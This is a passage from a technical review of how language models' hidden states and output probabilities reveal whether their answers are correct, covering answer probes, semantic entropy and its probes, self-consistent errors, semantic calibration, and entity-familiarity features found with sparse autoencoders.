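The scoring function can be external or internal. External functions use only the model's output probabilities, and the study tested three: the answer's probability, the geometric mean of its token probabilities, and P(True). Internal functions may use anything the model computes, and the study used a linear answer probe. A model has *hidden knowledge* if the internal function gives a higher average K than every external function by a statistically significant margin.

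The Volvo question had two correct candidates ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four incorrect ones ("BMW", "BMW Group", "BMW engines" and "Stellantis"), which makes eight pairs.

| Scoring function | Wrong answers ranked below "Volvo" | Wrong answers ranked below "Volvo Buses" | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 3 | 0 | 3/8 |
| Geometric mean per token | 2 | 0 | 2/8 |
| P(True) | 2 | 3 | 5/8 |
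| Probe | 4 | 4 | 8/8 |

P(True) gave "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same score, and a tie gets no credit. The probe's perfect K depends only on the order of its scores. All six of those scores were below 0.5, so a cut-off of 0.5 would have rejected every answer.

The full study used about 1,700 test questions on four kinds of fact: who someone's spouse is, who made a product, which label released a record, and who wrote a book. The models were Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, all post-trained. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers, had another language model grade them, and added the correct answer by hand if it was not among them. They trained the probe on about 2,000 other questions, an advantage that P(True) did not have.

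The probe had the highest average K for every model and every kind of fact. It beat the best external function by 40% on average, but by 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. P(True) was always the best external function, so even when judged by their outputs alone, these models were better at recognising a correct answer than at producing one.

A model sometimes ranks a correct answer above every incorrect one but almost never gives it. For 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 sampled answers was right. In 9% of all questions, the probe still ranked the hand-added correct answer above every incorrect one. The share was 7.2% when the researchers also required the model to give that answer a probability below 1%. The probe can't merely have learned to favour answers with a high probability under the model, because it would then have ranked these answers low. However, the added answers came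 from a database, and their style may have differed from the model's own wording.

This knowledge is hard to use. Choosing the sampled answer with the highest probe score raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%, while choosing by answer probability raised it to 22.3%. When the researchers added the missing correct answers to the candidates, choosing by probe score reached 32.0% accuracy. Most of the possible gain was therefore lost because the samples did not include the correct answer that would have scored highest.

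The results from the three models show that hidden knowledge exists in models with around 8 billion parameters and that its extent varies a lot. They don't show whether it grows or shrinks with size, because the models are nearly the same size and come from three companies with different training methods. The researchers left out larger models because of the compute they would have needed.

*LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on the effect of model size from OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data. The researchers wrote multiple-choice questions about things that appeared exactly once in that data. Accuracy rose from 54% at 7B to 61% at 13B and 68% at 32B, while a linear probe's score for separating correct from incorrect answers stayed between 82 and 84. The researchers warn that the two measures aren't directly comparable, but the trends suggest that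 larger models express more of what they encode. With five examples in the prompt, however, accuracy and the probe's score each rose by about four points between 7B and 32B, so whether the gap between them narrows with size depends on the prompt.

### How much is really hidden

A model's output may contain more information than its answers show. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* tested this by asking Qwen3 models whether a conclusion followed from a list of premises. The 0.6B model said yes all 1,200 times, although half the conclusions were invalid. But its margin, the difference between its output scores for "YES" and "NO", was usually larger for valid conclusions. The cut-off for answering "YES" was too low, and raising it to a single value fitted on other problems increased accuracy from 50% to 81%.

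| Model | AUROC of the margin | AUROC of the probe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.887 | 0.964 | 0.076 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.979 | 0.989 | 0.010 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.980 | 0.989 | 0.008 |

The researchers conclude that most of what earlier work called hidden knowledge is already in the output scores. That holds for their task, but a misplaced cut-off can't explain the *Inside-Out* result, because K depends only on the order of the answers, which moving a cut-off doesn't change. *Inside-Out* also compared its probe with P(True), a score very similar to the margin, and still found a gap. More knowledge may stay hidden when a model recalls obscure facts than when it checks short logical arguments.

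The shrinking difference should also be interpreted carefully, because both scores are close to the maximum in the larger models. At 8B, the probe's error is 0.011 and the margin's is 0.020, so the probe still removes almost half of the margin's ranking mistakes. On a harder task, in which the 0.6B model had to track an ant's position on a grid over two or three moves, the margin scored 0.59 and the probe 0.70.

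It is also unclear whether an answer probe measures a model's knowledge of itself. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) compared classifiers trained on the answering model's hidden states with classifiers trained on another model's. Because models often fail on the same questions, the second kind of classifier can do well without access to the answering model. Where the models disagreed, using the answering model's own hidden states gave an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none in mathematics.

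A model's hidden states can also help judge text that another model wrote. *Grounding Probes* (2026) had four observer models read text from other models, and linear probes on the observers' hidden states detected hallucinations with AUROCs of 0.879 to 0.894. When asked for a verdict instead, the Qwen observers scored 0.661 to 0.728 and Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.418, which is worse than guessing. An answer probe can therefore be much more accurate than a model's stated verdict without measuring self-knowledge.

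### Detecting and correcting errors

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues tested how well Gemma 3 27B checks its own answers. The model answered 7,227 trivia questions and stated its confidence in each answer. The researchers then showed it each answer, asked whether it was correct, and asked it to answer the question again. Its accuracy rose from 75.5% on the first attempt to 79.2% on the second. When checking its first answers, it judged 98% of the correct ones to be correct, but also 68% of the wrong ones.

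The researchers trained probes on the hidden state at the line break just after the answer, before the model received the request to check its work. For comparison, they combined the answer probability and stated confidence with other facts about the model's behaviour, such as how strongly it favoured "yes" over "no" when checking.

| What the predictor had to forecast | Combined behavioural signals (AUROC) | Probe (AUROC) |
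|---|---|---|
| The model's verdict on its answer | 0.908 | 0.986 |
| Its verdict, wrong answers only | 0.715 | 0.958 |
| Whether it would change a wrong answer | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Whether a changed answer would be right | 0.475 | 0.614 |

The first three rows are about what the model will do, and the high figures show that its verdict is mostly settled before anyone asks for it. They don't show how well the probe detects wrong answers. In the first two rows, the comparison also included whether the answer was correct, so the hidden state contained information about the verdict that neither correctness nor the two confidence measures supplied.

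Only the last row concerns correctness. It covers 856 wrong answers that Gemma changed, about a third of which became right. The behavioural signals did not help identify which ones, but the probe did somewhat better than chance. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the probe reached 0.774 against 0.568. This suggests that the hidden state contains some information about whether the model can find a better answer. The two models come from different families, so the smaller model's higher score is not evidence of a size effect.

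To find out which hidden states the model uses, Kumaran and colleagues replaced the vectors of the answer tokens with averages, after which Gemma could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones. They then restored the original hidden state at one token and one layer at a time. Restoring the last answer token at layer 15 recovered almost all of the ability, and restoring the line break at layer 30 recovered about 74%. Restoring either of two later tokens recovered none of it at any layer, even though probes could predict the verdict from those tokens too.

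Removing only the line break's information had no effect, apparently because the last answer token carries the same signal. In the middle layers, disrupting both hurt the model's performance more than disrupting the answer token alone, so the model uses some of the information that these probes find.

### Checking code and mathematics

Code is convenient for testing answer probes because automated tests can supply the labels. Klassert's *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) reached an AUROC of 0.90 on LiveCodeBench in the best settings. Probes on a single token did best, and more elaborate ways of choosing and combining tokens brought no consistent gain. When a program was known to be wrong, the best method ranked a faulty line among the three most suspicious 81% of the time.

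That AUROC doesn't prove that reading the program helped, because probes given only the question scored about as well for two small coding models on the same benchmark, though with a different definition of success.

Li and Zhu's hidden-state verifier ranks solutions to the same problem, so it can't succeed just by recognising hard problems. On GSM8K with Qwen3-1.7B, the best version had an average within-problem AUROC of 0.724, compared with 0.519 for a text-only verifier of similar size. A version that read only one hidden state, at the end of the solution, still reached 0.691. Using the hidden-state verifier to pick the best of eight solutions gave 86.9% accuracy, compared with 82.2% for the text-only one.

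The text-only verifier was a weak baseline because the researchers trained it from scratch, which gave it little chance to learn mathematics. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a text-based model trained specifically to check mathematical reasoning, still outperformed the hidden-state verifier on the harder benchmarks, but it needed roughly 100,000 times as much computation per solution. The hidden-state verifier needs so little computation because its inputs are hidden states that the model that wrote the solution has already computed.

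### New datasets and reworded statements

Answer probes often do much worse on data unlike their training data. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) trained a standard linear probe and a more elaborate version on two question-answering datasets and tested them on a third, using Qwen3 models of several sizes. Neither probe transferred reliably. The datasets differed in answer format and in the kinds of mistakes the models made, which probably explains much of the failure.

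Calibration can fail even when the task stays the same. The probes in *Grounding Probes* were well calibrated on a mixture of texts, 34.9% of which contained hallucinations. On texts from two models with hallucination rates near 10%, the probes' F1 score, which penalises both missed hallucinations and false alarms, fell to about 0.40 at the usual cut-off of 0.5. The cut-off needs adjusting, as it does for question-only probes on a new subject.

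Haller and colleagues tested whether true and false statements remain separable when only their wording changes. They added typos and stray punctuation, rearranged sentences into the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, negated them, and translated them into French and Spanish. They measured how AUROC changed with *perplexity*, which is higher when a model finds a text less predictable. Unlike in most transfer tests, they trained new probes on the altered statements, so a drop in AUROC can't be due to the probes having seen only the original wording.

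AUROC fell in all four datasets as the statements became less predictable. For Llama 3.1 8B on the simple true and false statements, the slope was −0.43 for the linear probe, −0.46 for the non-linear probe and −0.64 for P(True), with more negative values meaning a faster decline. These slopes are standardised, so they don't translate directly into lost points of AUROC. The decline was about as steep on questions that the model answered correctly in their original form. Llama 3.1 70B had the steepest decline of the models compared, so larger size did not make the probes more robust.

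Defenders of probes can reply that when a probe fails to transfer, the fault often lies with the trained classifier and not the hidden states. Negation is the clearest example. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, by Levinstein and Herrmann, had shown that Azaria and Mitchell's probes failed on negated statements. When Haller and colleagues trained a non-linear probe on negated statements, it did as well as on the originals, so the hidden states still contained the information that the earlier probes had failed to extract.

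Some probes also transfer well between similar tasks. Li and Zhu trained their verifier only on GSM8K or MATH problems and tested it on OlympiadBench, a set of much harder competition problems. For every size of Qwen3 from 1.7B to 14B, their verifier picked correct solutions more often than a text-only verifier with 55 million parameters. In the logic test with Qwen3-0.6B, the probe had an AUROC of at least 0.90 on each of 30 argument structures that were not in its training data. Orgad and colleagues had also found that probes could transfer between tasks that require similar skills.

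The reply is convincing for negation and related tasks, but it doesn't explain why newly trained probes got worse on misspelled or translated statements. The better defence for those results is that the test is artificial, since few users write in Yoda's word order and machine translation can change a statement's meaning. P(True) also declined faster than the probes on the simple statements, so asking the model directly would not have been safer.

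## Semantic entropy and the probes that estimate it

*Semantic entropy* measures how much the meaning of a model's answers varies when it answers the same question several times. Unlike correctness probes, it doesn't require examples marked right or wrong. The idea is that a model will answer consistently if it has learned the answer, and will give different answers if it hasn't. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced the measure in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues published a journal version in *Nature* in 2024.

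### Measuring disagreement in meaning

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, compute semantic entropy in three steps:

1. Sample ten answers to the question at temperature 1.
2. Group the answers by meaning. A separate language model judges whether one answer *entails* another, meaning that the second must be true if the first is. Two answers belong in the same cluster only if each entails the other.
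3. Treat the share of answers in a cluster C as its probability, p(C), and add up over all clusters:

H = −Σ p(C) ln p(C)

Suppose that, of ten answers to "What is the capital of Australia?", seven say Canberra in one wording or another, two say Sydney and one says Melbourne. Then

H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give the maximum, ln 10, or about 2.30. If all ten say Canberra, they form one cluster with probability 1, and the entropy is 0. But the entropy is also 0 if all ten say Sydney, so it can't distinguish knowledge from a mistake that the model repeats every time.

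The grouping can also separate answers that agree. "Sydney, on the coast" entails "Sydney", but not the reverse, so a judge that requires entailment in both directions would count two meanings and overstate the model's uncertainty.

*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on trivia questions. Semantic entropy detected wrong answers with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.88. It does much worse on some tasks. For one model in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026), it scored 0.767 on simple arithmetic word problems but 0.525 on GSM8K, which is close to guessing.

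Estimating semantic entropy by sampling ten answers and comparing them takes five to ten times as much computation as just answering. In *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025) estimate it with fewer samples. The counting formula is crude when there are few samples. If the first two agree, it returns exactly 0, although a third might have differed. The new method starts with a prior over how the model distributes probability across meanings, and updates it with each sample. It also uses the probabilities the model assigns to its own sentences. If the exact text "Canberra" has a probability of 0.6, that meaning must have a probability of at least 0.6, however few samples there are. Sampling stops once the estimate is precise enough, so questions with varied answers get more samples.

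On average, this method needed 59% as many samples as the older estimators to reach the same AUROC. For Llama 2 7B on trivia, it reached an AUROC of 0.737 with two samples, compared with 0.670 for simple counting. With five samples the gap was smaller, at 0.763 against 0.734. A larger model did not clearly help. With five samples, Mistral Small 24B did slightly better than Llama 3.2 3B on three datasets but much worse on trivia, at 0.691 against 0.792.

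### Reading entropy from a single hidden state

A *semantic entropy probe* is a logistic regression that predicts from a model's hidden states whether semantic entropy is high or low. Once trained, it needs no sampling. To build the training set, Kossen and colleagues had a model give its most likely answer to each question and saved the hidden states. They then sampled ten more answers to each question, computed the semantic entropy and labelled it "high" or "low". The cut-off minimises the total squared distance between each entropy and the average of its group. With entropies of 0, 0.2, 1.5 and 1.9, for example, it falls between 0.2 and 1.5.

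The researchers tried a question-only probe, which uses the last token of the question, and an answer probe, which uses the last token of the answer. With answers of a few words, the signal generally grew stronger towards the later layers. With full-sentence answers, it more often peaked in the middle layers, perhaps because the last layers mainly choose the next word.

The probes distinguished high from low semantic entropy with AUROCs between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and dataset. Probes that read the hidden state at the question's last token scored only slightly lower, so that state contains information about how much the answers will vary before the model has written any of them. Some of the best results are misleading because the biomedical dataset BioASQ has many yes-or-no questions, which leave little room for answers to differ, and a probe can score well just by recognising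 those questions.

The researchers got better evidence by putting a passage containing the answer before each trivia question. This lowered Llama 2 7B's average semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions fell too, although it had been trained only on questions without passages.

Kossen and colleagues then used the entropy probes to detect wrong answers and compared them with correctness probes. On the datasets used for training, the two performed about equally well. The entropy probe's average AUROC ranged from 2.8 points above the correctness probe's to 2.0 points below it, where a point is 0.01. For Llama 2 7B, the correctness probe did better at most layers on three of the four datasets. On datasets that neither probe had been trained on, the entropy probe did better for every model.

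| Model | Answers | Entropy probe's lead on unfamiliar datasets (AUROC points) |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 3.8B | Short | 9.9 ± 2.9 |
| Mistral 7B | Short | 10.5 ± 3.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | Short | 7.7 ± 1.3 |
| Llama 2 70B | Short | 7.9 ± 3.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | Full sentence | 2.2 ± 0.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | Full sentence | 6.2 ± 1.9 |

The lead was almost the same for Llama 2 at 7B and 70B, so it doesn't seem to depend on model size. Semantic entropy computed from ten samples still beat both kinds of probe.

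The researchers offer two explanations for the better transfer. The first is that semantic entropy is a property of the model itself, while correctness also depends on outside facts and noisy grading. They support this with their finding that entropy was easier than correctness to predict from the hidden states. The second is that a correctness probe may learn features of its training set, such as which topics the model is good at, that don't help on other datasets. This explanation seems more convincing because the gap appears only on new datasets, whereas noisy labels should also hurt on familiar ones.

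### Later tests of the probes

Phillips and colleagues trained both kinds of probe on newer models, reading the last token before the answer. These are their AUROCs for detecting wrong answers to trivia questions:

| Model | Semantic entropy (ten samples) | Semantic entropy probe | Correctness probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.723 | 0.813 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.779 | 0.888 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.748 | 0.752 |
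| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.729 | 0.750 |

The entropy probe came last for every model. On biomedical questions it matched the correctness probe, averaging 0.723 against 0.721, but on a harder medical set it fell behind again, averaging 0.610 against 0.659 and scoring only 0.539 for Ministral 8B, barely above chance. Each test set had only about 150 questions, so small differences mean little. The study trained and tested the probes on the same dataset, so it did not test the entropy probes' main advantage.

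The two probes work better together. Their combination averaged 0.824 on trivia across the four models, almost the same as the 0.826 from semantic entropy with ten samples. Adding the correctness probe to full semantic entropy was less useful, since it raised the average on trivia to 0.839 but lowered it on both medical datasets.

Published scores for "semantic entropy probes" are not always comparable. The benchmark *OpenHalDet* (2026) includes a method with that name but trains it on labels of correct and hallucinated answers. The method is therefore a correctness probe, and its results do not measure the benefits of training on entropy.

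### Training without an answer key

A semantic entropy probe can be trained on questions whose answers nobody knows. Creating the labels takes computing time, because the model must answer each training question ten more times. A developer could use questions that people ask a chatbot, or unsolved research questions, which have no labels for training a correctness probe. This could provide far more training data, and it avoids grading mistakes.

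The drawback of these probes is that they learn to predict whether a model's answers agree with each other, which doesn't guarantee that the answers are correct. When a model gives the same wrong answer every time, the training label is "low entropy", and the probe learns to treat such questions as safe. Nobody can detect this failure on questions that nobody can answer. A low predicted entropy for an unsolved problem means that the model would probably repeat its answer. How often such answers are right has to be estimated from other questions with known answers, so entropy probes, like correctness probes, still need some labelled questions to set a cut-off.

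### Mistakes that a model repeats

Semantic entropy is zero when all the sampled answers fall into one cluster, so it misses mistakes that a model repeats in every sample. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) found that the share of hallucinations with this pattern ranged from 39% on a set of ambiguous questions to 99% on summaries of financial documents.

Even when a question's answers formed a single cluster, token-level uncertainty was typically higher for hallucinations than for correct answers on six of seven datasets. But the overlap was large. Depending on the dataset, 21% to 56% of these hallucinations had lower token-level uncertainty than the median correct answer.

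Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how well several methods find such mistakes. They called a model's most likely answer a *self-consistent* error if it was wrong and all 15 sampled answers had the same meaning as it. The table shows the range of AUROCs across two datasets and four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

| Method | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
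|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.36 to 0.54 |
| Answer probability | 0.65 to 0.86 | 0.46 to 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67 to 0.85 | 0.53 to 0.75 |
| Answer probe | 0.86 to 0.96 | 0.75 to 0.86 |
| Answer probe plus a second model's hidden states | 0.89 to 0.98 | 0.81 to 0.93 |

Semantic entropy collapses largely because of how self-consistent errors are defined. The researchers selected errors on which the samples agreed, while the samples disagreed on some of the correct answers, so the errors often had lower entropy and ranked as safer. The answer probe's results are more informative because the definition doesn't force them down. Its AUROC was 6 to 13 points lower on self-consistent errors, but it still found many that semantic entropy missed. Phillips and colleagues saw something similar in Qwen3 4B, where many right and wrong trivia answers had zero entropy but received different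 scores from the correctness probe.

Adding a second model helps because different models tend to repeat different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. This approach takes more compute than a probe on the first model alone, because the second model has to read the answer, but it avoids repeated sampling.

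Tan and colleagues found that in Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models from 1B to 72B parameters, errors that vary between samples became much rarer with size, while self-consistent errors, where the model repeats the same wrong answer, stayed about as common or increased slightly. Semantic entropy therefore misses a larger share of the errors that larger models make.

Reasoning before answering also makes mistakes more repeatable. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, used two Qwen3 models whose reasoning mode can be switched on and off, which keeps the parameters identical. For each problem with n wrong answers, of which n_a gave the particular answer a, the study computed the chance that two different samples from the wrong answers agree:

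collision = Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

If five wrong answers split four to one, the share of pairs that agree is (4 × 3 + 1 × 0) / (5 × 4) = 0.6. On 500 competition maths problems, the average share rose from 0.379 to 0.509 for the 8B model when reasoning was on, and from 0.297 to 0.487 for the 32B model. It rose on all five benchmarks for both models. It also rose when the comparison included only problems that the model got wrong in both modes, so the increase isn't just a result of the easier errors disappearing.

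With reasoning, the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right also fell, from 36.9% to 13.6% on average. Users will therefore see fewer errors, though the ones that remain are harder to detect by sampling.

### Calibration over meanings

The share of answers in the largest cluster can also serve as a confidence score, which is 0.7 in the Canberra example. A model has *semantic calibration* if this score matches how often the most common answer is right.

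*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) tested this in models from 0.5B to 72B parameters. The study sampled 50 answers per question on two maths datasets and two sets of factual questions. The models answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or after step-by-step reasoning. Combining models, datasets and answer styles gave more than 650 experiments.

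Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence, including those with a billion parameters or fewer. Larger models gave more correct answers, but accuracy did not correlate with calibration error. In the multiple-choice tests of Kadavath and colleagues, by contrast, calibration improved with size. The findings are compatible because the earlier study measured the probability of an answer letter, while this one measured agreement between freely written answers.

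A small model can be well calibrated without having much knowledge. On hard questions, it can be calibrated because its answers are scattered and usually wrong. A well-calibrated small model can also be worse than a larger one at ranking its answers.

The explanation starts from the loss that pretraining minimises, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual text. Suppose that a model puts 70% of its probability on its favourite meaning for a group of questions, but that meaning is right only 60% of the time. The part of the loss that depends on this split is

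−(0.6 ln 0.7 + 0.4 ln 0.3) = 0.696

If the model lowered the probability of every wording of its favourite answer so that the total was 60%, this would fall to

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4) = 0.673

If a model is miscalibrated, an easy improvement is therefore still available. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model has perfect semantic calibration exactly when no such improvement exists. They then assume that pretraining finds any improvement that is easy for the model to learn. This assumption is plausible, but they only partly justify it with theory.

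The improvement is easy only if the model has some internal estimate of how its answers will be distributed before it starts answering, because it must adjust its first token to shift probability away from "Canberra" in all its wordings. Kossen and colleagues' probes are independent evidence that such information exists, since they predicted high or low entropy from the question's last token.

This theory predicts that calibration will fail in two cases, and the researchers observed both. The first is after preference tuning, which replaces the pretraining loss with a different goal. They compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one trained to imitate example answers, and one then trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The first two were better calibrated than the third, which was clearly miscalibrated. Across the study, post-trained models were typically overconfident.

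The second failure occurs in step-by-step reasoning, because a model often can't predict its final answer before it has done the work. Base models that reasoned through maths problems were miscalibrated, usually underconfident. On GSM8K, the most common answer was almost always right, but its share of the samples was well below 100%. The researchers also trained small add-ons to Qwen2.5 base models from 0.5B to 14B to predict the distribution of the model's final answers from the question alone. Calibration was worse where this prediction was harder, as the theory implies.

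If a base model is well calibrated, a meaning that takes up nearly all its samples should nearly always be right, so few such answers should be self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues studied post-trained models and sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which makes answers agree more. Both choices probably made self-consistent errors more common than in a base model at temperature 1. But calibration is measured on average over a dataset, and Nakkiran and colleagues expect it to fail on questions about popular misconceptions.

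Two papers try to restore calibration at the level of meaning. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) rescales the token probabilities. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) instead trains the model with a reward that depends on whether an answer is right and how far the model's other answers agree with it.

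### Long scientific answers

In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) tested whether agreement remains a good confidence score when models write long scientific answers. They collected 685,000 responses from up to 20 models on seven datasets. Average response length ranged from 286 tokens on simple arithmetic to 2,403 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. For the long answers, they used only post-trained models and compared four confidence scores on the same responses.

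Of the four methods, only the share of ten answers that agreed was well calibrated. P(True) was close to 1 for many models whether or not the answer was right, and stated confidence also clustered at high values. The fourth method multiplied the confidences of all the tokens in an answer, so long answers scored near zero.

The researchers present this as an extension of Nakkiran and colleagues' finding to harder tasks, but that earlier study found that post-training and step-by-step reasoning both damaged calibration. Part of the difference may come from the measurements. One of the new study's main measures is the correlation between confidence and accuracy, which would be perfect even if confidence were 20 points too low at every level. For multiple-choice questions, the models also judged each option separately as right or wrong, which may make agreement on the correct verdict easier than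 when a model must produce its own answer.

Althoubi cites contrary evidence on GPQA from an experiment by Ding, in which GPT-4.1 was wrong 48% of the time on questions where more than 80% of its samples agreed. The figure is uncertain because the data came from separate runs by students who did not record the exact model version. Müller and colleagues themselves say that agreement stops being reliable when a model repeats the same mistake, when questions are ambiguous, or when answers are grouped incorrectly. They saw no sign that any of these was a systematic problem in their tests, but those tests covered only numerical and multiple-choice tasks, where grouping answers is much easier than deciding whether two pages of scientific explanation mean the same thing.

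## Which cues the probes rely on

A high AUROC shows that a probe's scores distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but not which cue the probe relies on. It could be how hard the question is for everybody, how famous its subject is, how consistently the model would answer, or what this particular model knows. An ordinary test set can't separate these cues, because questions about famous subjects tend to be easy, and models tend to answer easy questions consistently and correctly. Separating them requires questions for which the cues would predict different probe scores.

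| Cue | What to expect if a probe relies on it | Test |
|---|---|---|
| General difficulty | Another model's hidden states predict success equally well | Questions that one model gets right and another gets wrong |
| Fame | High scores for any question about a well-known name | Obscure questions about famous people |
| Consistency | High scores for mistakes that the model repeats every time | Questions on which the model reliably picks the same wrong answer |
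| The model's own limits | Scores that follow this model where models differ, and stay low for confident mistakes | All three tests above |

### Difficulty and the test across two models

Kadavath and colleagues compared two base models with 12 billion parameters and the same architecture. Model A trained on four repetitions of a high-quality dataset, and model B on one copy of that dataset mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. Both then learned to predict P(IK) on trivia. In the test set, A alone answered 650 questions correctly, and B alone answered another 826.

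| Trivia questions | Mean P(IK), model A | Mean P(IK), model B |
|---|---|---|
| The 650 that only A answered correctly | 0.463 | 0.409 |
| The 826 that only B answered correctly | 0.408 | 0.477 |

Each model gave higher P(IK) scores to the questions that only it could answer, by 0.055 for A and 0.068 for B. If P(IK) measured difficulty alone, both models would have given similar scores to the same questions. The differences are small, and A's average stayed below 0.5 even on questions that only A got right. But the test was demanding, because the models shared training text and probably differed mainly on questions that neither could answer reliably.

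The researchers also trained each model to predict the other's successes. Both models predicted A's successes equally well, with an AUROC of 0.863. For B's successes, B scored 0.872 and A scored 0.846. On average, a model's advantage in predicting itself was only 0.013.

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, found that larger models had no advantage in predicting their own success. They fine-tuned Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict success on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, without seeing the models' answers. The two were about equally good at predicting either model. In the main comparison, Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. Llama answered 78.3% of the questions correctly, so always predicting that it would succeed would have scored about as well. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure for detecting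 self-knowledge here. When the predictors could also see the answers, Qwen judged both models better than Llama did, most likely because it knew more of the correct answers itself.

Comparing models over all questions can also hide self-knowledge. The three models in *Masked by Consensus* were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems, so a probe on Gemma's hidden states could predict Llama's success by predicting Gemma's. On factual questions where the models differed, the 5% advantage of a model's own hidden states appeared in all nine comparisons. This advantage grew from the early-to-middle layers onwards, which fits the idea that it comes from recalling facts.

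The 5% may overstate the benefit of using a model's own hidden states. The researchers trained the probes on all questions but tested them only on those where the models differed. A probe that had learned to use signs of Gemma's success would be misled by them on those questions. But this could happen only if Gemma's hidden states contained information specific to Gemma, so the result is still good evidence that some factual self-knowledge exists.

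Another way to rule out question difficulty as the cue is to compare two answers to the same question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) did this with a model that passes its hidden states through the same layers several times. Across different questions, hidden states from early in the model's reasoning added little to a baseline that included question difficulty, but they could still separate right from wrong answers to the same question. This comparison doesn't work for question-only probes, because they give each question a single score.

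### Familiar names

A probe can rely on fame only if the model's hidden states reflect whether a name is familiar. They do, and researchers found the signals with *sparse autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a hidden state h as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ

Each direction d is called a *feature*, the number a in front of it is the feature's activation, and b is a constant vector. The list contains several times as many features as the hidden state has numbers. Training penalises the network for reproducing hidden states inaccurately and for using many features, so nearly all the activations are zero for any one token. The features' meanings are not set in advance, and researchers infer them after training from the texts that activate each feature.

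Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, counted it as unknown if the model got every fact wrong, and discarded the rest. They then gave each feature a score:

s = (share of known names that activate it) − (share of unknown names that activate it)

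A few features scored highly for all four kinds of name, and others scored highly with the sign reversed. The highest-scoring features were in the middle layers. In the 2B model, a "known" feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and an "unknown" feature was active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced a related circuit in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a tool that approximates the model's MLP blocks with sparse features and maps how these affect one another. In a conversation with a user, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen it. When someone asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model therefore apologises and says it has no record of him. For Michael Jordan, "known entity" and "known answer" features suppress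 the "can't answer" group, and the model answers "Basketball".

Both teams tested their explanations by changing features inside the model.

| Model | Change | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Strengthen the "unknown" feature | Unknown names | Refusal almost every time |
| Gemma 2 2B | Strengthen the "known" feature | Unknown names | Slightly fewer refusals, some replaced by invented answers |
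| Gemma 2 2B | Remove the "unknown" direction from the weights | Unknown names | Far fewer refusals |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Strengthen "known answer" features | Michael Batkin's sport | A seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Weaken "known answer" features | Michael Jordan's sport | Sometimes "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Strengthen "unknown name" features | Michael Jordan's sport | Not enough to cause a refusal |

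These results are good evidence that the features influence whether a model answers. Ferrando and colleagues found the features in base models, but the same features also controlled refusals in the chat versions, so post-training probably reused an existing signal. The features also affect recall. Some attention heads in later layers retrieve facts about a name, and strengthening the "unknown" feature made these heads attend less to the name, even when the model could normally recall facts about that name.

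This account is incomplete. The pushes in Gemma were about twice the length of the hidden state, and the effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Lindsey and colleagues also needed strong interventions and concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. They chose their examples from the successes of a method that gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

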